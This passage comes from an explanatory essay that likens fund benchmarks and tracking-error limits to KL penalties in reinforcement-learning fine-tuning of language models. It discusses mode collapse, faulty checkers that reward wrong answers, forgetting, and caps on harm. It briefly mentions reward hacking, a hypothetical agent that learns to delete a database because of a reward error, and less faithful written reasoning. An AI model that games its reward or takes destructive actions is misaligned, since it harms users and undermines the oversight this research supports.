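$$\sigma_B^2 + \frac{G^2}{d} + \frac{2G(\mu_B-\mu_C)}{d}$$

An efficient portfolio with the same return, μ_B + G, has less variance than this. The difference is

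$$\sigma_B^2 - \sigma_C^2 - \frac{(\mu_B-\mu_C)^2}{d}$$

G cancels out, leaving only the extra variance of the index compared with an efficient portfolio that has the same return. The manager's fund keeps exactly that much unnecessary variance however far she moves from the index. The trades that produce a given lead at the lowest tracking error are the same for every index, so they don't correct the faults of any particular one.

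The table shows an invented example. The index returns 7% with a volatility of 15%, the least volatile portfolio returns 5% with a volatility of 10%, and the best available information ratio is 0.5.

| Portfolio | Expected return | Total volatility | Tracking error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Index | 7.0% | 15.0% | 0% |
| Highest return within the tracking-error limit | 9.0% | 16.5% | 4.0% |
| Same, with total volatility capped at 15% | 8.7% | 15.0% | 4.0% |
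| Least volatile within the tracking-error limit | 6.3% | 12.3% | 4.0% |
| Efficient portfolio with a 9% return | 9.0% | 12.8% | 11.2% |

The last portfolio is as profitable as the second and much safer, but a manager with a 4% limit can't hold it.

Jorion proposed keeping the tracking-error limit and also capping total volatility, for instance at the index's level. In the example, the cap lowers return by 0.3 points and volatility by 1.5 points. Return falls less than volatility because portfolios with the same tracking error form an ellipse on a chart of return against variance, and the ellipse is flat near the top. The cap only partly fixes the problem, because an efficient portfolio could earn the same 8.7% with a volatility of 12.5%.

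Two limits can also conflict, as Palomba and Riccetti point out for a related pair. No portfolio in the example with a tracking error of 4% has a volatility below 12.3%. A client who wants 12% has to loosen the tracking-error limit, and 5% would be enough. Letting the manager move further from the index can therefore make the fund safer. (All these formulas assume unlimited short selling.)

It is less clear how much Roll's inefficiency costs in practice. Alankar and colleagues simulated portfolios of American stocks and bonds from 2004 to 2026 under a range of tracking-error limits. They found no statistically significant difference in Sharpe ratio, which is return above cash per unit of total volatility. The cost of the limits rose sharply in crises, which preceded the highest returns and put boards under the most pressure to reduce risk. A mix of stocks and bonds probably leaves less room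 for inefficiency than a choice among hundreds of companies, so the result may not hold for stock pickers.

### What benchmarks do to prices and to managers

When many managers follow the same index, their choices can also move prices. Suppose investors can expect the market to return 5 points more than cash. A stock with a beta of 0.6 should then return 3 points more than cash, but this one is underpriced and will return 4. That makes it a bargain for anyone who cares about total risk. But a manager who has to beat the index has little reason to buy it, because it will probably trail the index by a point and add to her tracking error. An overpriced stock with a beta of 1.4 might return 6 points more than cash when it should return 7, but it still beats the index. If she can't borrow, she has reason to avoid the bargain and may even buy the overpriced stock.

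Baker, Bradley and Wurgler (2011), in *Benchmarks as Limits to Arbitrage*, used this argument to help explain why risky American stocks had done badly. A dollar invested in the least volatile fifth of stocks in January 1968 grew to about $60 by the end of 2008, while a dollar in the most volatile fifth shrank to 58 cents. Their explanation also assumes that some investors like volatile stocks and bid up their prices. Benchmarks then discourage professionals from betting against those stocks. The returns fit this explanation, but they don't show how much of the gap comes from benchmarks.

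Buffa, Vayanos and Woolley (2022), in *Asset Management Contracts and Equilibrium Prices*, built a theoretical model in which managers' contracts and stock prices affect each other. Investors who can't fully trust a manager tie her pay to an index, which makes her reluctant to bet against mispriced stocks. Betting against an overvalued stock exposes her to more risk relative to the index than buying an undervalued one. The model therefore predicts that overvaluation lasts longer and that the market as a whole ends up too expensive.

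Benchmarks can also protect investors from managers' incentive, described earlier, to gamble in the hope of attracting new money. *Offsetting the Implicit Incentives* (Basak, Pavlova and Shapiro, 2008) presents a model in which a risk limit defined relative to a benchmark reduces the resulting harm. A benchmarked fund can be inefficient in Roll's sense and still serve its client better than an unconstrained manager would. Similarly, a KL penalty can be worth its distortions if the AI model would otherwise learn seriously bad behavior from the reward.

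### Answers that earn the same reward

A KL penalty also preserves faults of its baseline, and the algebra is just as simple. The best policy multiplies the reference's probability for each answer by exp(reward/β). GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, compare two answers by dividing one probability by the other:

$$\frac{\pi(y_1)}{\pi(y_2)} = \frac{\rho(y_1)}{\rho(y_2)}\;\exp\!\left(\frac{r(y_1)-r(y_2)}{\beta}\right)$$

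If two answers earn the same reward, the ratio of their probabilities stays what it was under the reference model, whatever the penalty weight β. Suppose the reference model solves a problem by one correct method 9% of the time and by another 1%. Training that makes every answer correct would raise these to 90% and 10%, and lowering β further would not change that split.

The opposite problem appears when the rewards differ slightly. With a β of 0.001, a reward gap of 0.1 multiplies the odds of the better answer over the other by about 10⁴³. At less extreme values, β determines whether a common answer with a lower reward beats a rare one with a higher reward. In one simulation, the formula predicted that the rarer answer would overtake the other once β fell below 0.13, and this happened between 0.15 and 0.10.

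GX-Chen and colleagues trained a Qwen model with 3 billion parameters to pick 1 or 2 at random, with the same reward for either. At values of β from 0.001 to 0.03, all runs but one ended with the model giving only one answer. In most of those runs the answer was 1, the number the original model preferred.

The formula doesn't fully account for this. It predicts that the original preference will persist, but not that the other answer will disappear or that some runs will settle on 2. Something in the training process must have added to the imbalance. A likely cause is a tendency that *Wrong the Same Way*, discussed below, derives for ordinary gradient steps: among equally rewarded answers to a prompt, the more probable one becomes even more probable relative to the others until the model is always right.

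Whether the penalty causes mode collapse is also debatable. According to *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), maximizing average reward pushes the model toward collapse, and the KL penalty only counteracts this. That seems right for answers with different rewards, since a higher penalty weight β keeps more of the reference model's variety. When answers have equal rewards, the penalty keeps the model close to the reference's proportions, which is a distortion only if the developer wanted different ones.

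GX-Chen and colleagues' remedy, called MARA, gives a bonus to good answers that the reference rarely writes. For every answer y above a reward threshold, it replaces the reward with

$$r(z) + \beta\,\log\frac{\rho(z)}{\rho(y)}$$

where z is a good answer that the reference writes often. In the example with two methods and a β of 0.1, the rarer method gets a bonus of 0.22, and the best policy uses both equally often. The bonus exactly offsets the extra penalty for moving toward the rarer method. Answers below the threshold get no bonus, so the penalty still holds the model near the reference there.

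On the task with 1 and 2, many MARA runs learned to give both numbers about equally often. The benefit was less clear when the researchers trained a small chat model on open-ended requests. The table shows the score from a reward model not used in training and two measures of variety. RLOO is another standard training method.

| Method | Reward | Distinct kinds of answer | Variety of meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
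| Before training | 1.17 | 4.01 | 0.220 |
| GRPO | 1.32 | 3.96 | 0.193 |
| RLOO | 1.28 | 3.88 | 0.192 |
| MARA, reverse KL | 1.45 | 4.14 | 0.186 |
| MARA, forward KL | 1.60 | 4.62 | 0.193 |

Ordinary training barely changed the number of distinct kinds of answer (standard error about 0.25), but it made the answers more alike in meaning, and MARA did not reverse that. In two drug-design tasks, MARA found about 4% more high-scoring molecules than the standard method at a looser threshold and 11% to 12% more at a stricter one. Its molecules were about as varied in structure as the standard method's. So the loss of variety can be extreme when a task has two interchangeable answers and mild in conversation.

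### When the penalty protects wrong answers

The ratio formula also applies to a right answer and a wrong one if an automatic checker accepts both. Li, Pandey and Chen (2026), in *Wrong the Same Way*, studied this case in a setting small enough to compute every probability exactly. They trained a transformer with about 100,000 parameters on 64 single-digit multiplication problems. For each problem, the checker accepted the right answer and one wrong one. Before reinforcement learning, the model was right 44% of the time, and wrong answers made up about 13% of its accepted answers. The best policy under a KL penalty leaves that share unchanged for any β.

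Whether training without a penalty raised or lowered the share of wrong answers depended on the checker's mistakes. The model uses the same parameters for every problem, so when the checker rejects an answer to one problem, the model also becomes less likely to give that answer to others. In one condition, the checker accepted each wrong answer on only one of the 64 problems. Rejections on the other 63 made that answer less likely, and the share of wrong answers fell to 2.5%. In another condition, the checker accepted the same wrong answer on every problem, so no rejections made it less likely. The share of wrong answers averaged 16% but varied widely between runs. At a learning rate three times as high, it rose by 60 percentage points.

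A KL penalty pulls the model back toward the original mix in both conditions. In the first condition, this removed a benefit of training. With β at 0.3, the wrong share returned to its starting level and accuracy fell from 97.8% to 82.1%. The return to the original mix explains about two-thirds of that loss, because a model that gave only accepted answers in their original proportions would be right 87% of the time. The rest must come from answers the checker rejects, which training doesn't fully remove under such a strong penalty. In the second condition, returning to the original mix would help, at least at the higher learning rate.

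A developer usually doesn't know in advance which condition applies. Li and colleagues suggest checking whether the wrong answers the checker accepts are ones the model already gives to many problems. They compared two ways of repairing a faulty checker, each of which removed the same number of mistakes. The model was 98.7% accurate when the repair stopped the checker from accepting the one wrong answer it had accepted everywhere, and 90.9% accurate when the repair removed scattered mistakes instead. At the higher learning rate, the gap was 38 points.

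The experiment clearly shows that a penalty can preserve errors that training would have removed. But it is weak evidence about how often this happens in language models, because the researchers deliberately put the wrong answers into the model and used a β of 0.3, which is 300 times the 0.001 that DeepSeek used for R1-Zero.

### Solutions that disappear and learning that stalls

Huang and colleagues found that neither a weak nor a strong penalty worked on a mathematics model, which either got worse after a delay or stopped improving. To find out why, they measured the KL divergence in both directions after 100 more training steps. Raising the penalty weight β greatly reduced the reverse KL, but the forward KL fell much more slowly. The model had mostly stopped writing things the reference model would not write, but it had also stopped using some of the reference model's solutions.

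They attribute this to the "mode-seeking" nature of reverse KL. GX-Chen and colleagues dispute that general explanation, arguing that reverse KL forces a choice between solutions only when the model is too simple to represent them all, as when one bell curve has to fit two peaks. A language model is flexible enough to keep several. Another possible reason is that developers estimate the penalty from the new model's outputs, so once a solution has disappeared from them, its absence barely affects the estimate.

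Huang and colleagues' method, ARMOR, supplies the missing solutions by including one correct answer written by the reference in each group of attempts at a problem. Training optimizes a mixture of the new policy and the reference. On AIME 2025, accuracy rose from 15.2% to 18.1% for a model with 7 billion parameters and from 28.1% to 34.5% for one with 8 billion. The gains on AIME 2024 were larger, but the researchers had used that test to choose which checkpoints to report. The reference's answers alone were enough to keep training stable, while the mixture raised the best score. When ARMOR was applied to a different training method, the gain on AIME 2025 was only 0.2 points.

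Other methods keep the penalty but modify how it works. In *Adaptive Divergence Regularized Policy Optimization for Fine-tuning Generative Models*, Fan, Wei and colleagues describe the same dilemma, in which a strong penalty preserves abilities but limits gains and a weak one risks instability or reward hacking. Their method adjusts the penalty's strength automatically. *SAGE*, presented at ICML 2026, instead uses signals such as the model's uncertainty to reshape the reference, so that the penalty doesn't concentrate learning on methods the model already favors.

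The UK AI Security Institute reported in June 2026 that a KL penalty can make a model's written reasoning a less faithful account of its behavior.

### What staying close preserves

Keeping a model near its starting point also makes it forget less of what it already knew, a benefit that the reward for a new task doesn't capture. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) compared reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning. The researchers trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics, science questions or software tool use, and a robot model on picking up a can, then tested each model on unrelated tasks. At the same level of skill on the new task, reinforcement learning had left the old skills nearly intact, while supervised fine-tuning had damaged them, most severely in the mathematics experiment.

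Their explanation is that, as mentioned earlier, reinforcement learning usually finds a solution close to the original model among the many that would work. Suppose a model has to classify handwritten digits as even or odd, and any even label counts as correct for an even digit. For one image of an even digit, the original model gives even labels a total probability of 70%, including 5% for "0". Scaling up all the even labels in proportion makes the model always right on that image, with a reverse KL of 0.36 nats from the original. Supervised training on the label "0" also makes it always right, but with a reverse KL of 3.0 nats.

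Shenfeld and colleagues ran an experiment of this kind with a small network that had learned to recognize both digits and clothing. They trained it further on digits alone and measured how much worse it became at recognizing clothing. The forward KL from the original network, measured only on the digits, explained 96% of the variation in forgetting. Reverse KL explained 93%, and measures of how far the network's weights had moved explained between 34% and 58%.

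Another experiment used supervised training on the correct labels calculated to keep the network closest to the original. This caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning did. It is the paper's best evidence that distance from the original network matters rather than the training method, because the experiment changed that distance on purpose.

The 96% figure is for that small network. For the language models, the same type of curve explained 71% of the variation. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) found a weaker connection in its own experiments, where a larger divergence did not always go with more forgetting. The correlation between forward KL and the drop on other tasks was 0.52, so a straight-line fit explains only 27% of the variation.

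None of Shenfeld and colleagues' reinforcement learning runs used a KL penalty. Their results are evidence that a small distance protects old skills, but not that a penalty is needed to keep the distance small.

A developer who penalizes reverse KL should still test the old skills directly, because the penalty can leave forward KL high, and forward KL was the best predictor of forgetting in the small network.

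### Adding a limit on harm

Jorion's repair suggests that an AI developer could similarly keep the penalty for distance and add a cap on expected harm that doesn't depend on the reference. Dai, Pan and colleagues built something close to this in *Safe RLHF* (2023). They trained a second model on people's judgments of which answers were harmful, and adjusted a separate penalty during training to keep the average harm score below a limit. The following account of how the two limits would interact is based on analysis rather than experiment.

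If h is the harm an answer does and λ is the price needed to meet the cap, the best policy becomes

$$\pi(y) \;\propto\; \rho(y)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r(y)-\lambda\,h(y)}{\beta}\right)$$

A harm charge changes the relative probability of two answers with the same reward if one is more harmful. In the earlier database example, a mistake in the reward raised the agent's rate of deletion from one in a million to 1%, at a β of 0.1. A harm charge of 0.69 on each deletion would lower the rate to one in 100,000. The charge doesn't apply to saving work, so the agent can still learn to save more reliably. Doubling β, the remedy considered earlier, would reduce deletions less and also limit how much the agent learns about saving.

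The two limits can conflict, as they can for a fund. Suppose the reference policy does something harmful in 10% of cases and the developer wants no more than 0.1%. The new policy has to move at least 0.10 nats from the reference at that decision. If the distance budget allows only 0.05, no policy satisfies both limits, and the developer has to loosen the budget to make the agent that safe.

The analogy is weakest in measurement. A client can estimate total volatility from the same returns used for tracking error, but a developer needs a separate score for harm, which is another proxy with its own errors. Harms that the score misses are subject only to the original penalty. It is also hard to verify that a harm is rare. To be 95% confident that an agent deletes the database less than once in 100,000 decisions, a tester would need to observe about 300,000 decisions without a deletion.

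A confirmation step built into the tool is simpler than a limit on expected harm when the act is as easy to recognize as deleting a database. The limit would be more useful for harms that vary in degree, such as misleading advice, but those are harder to score.
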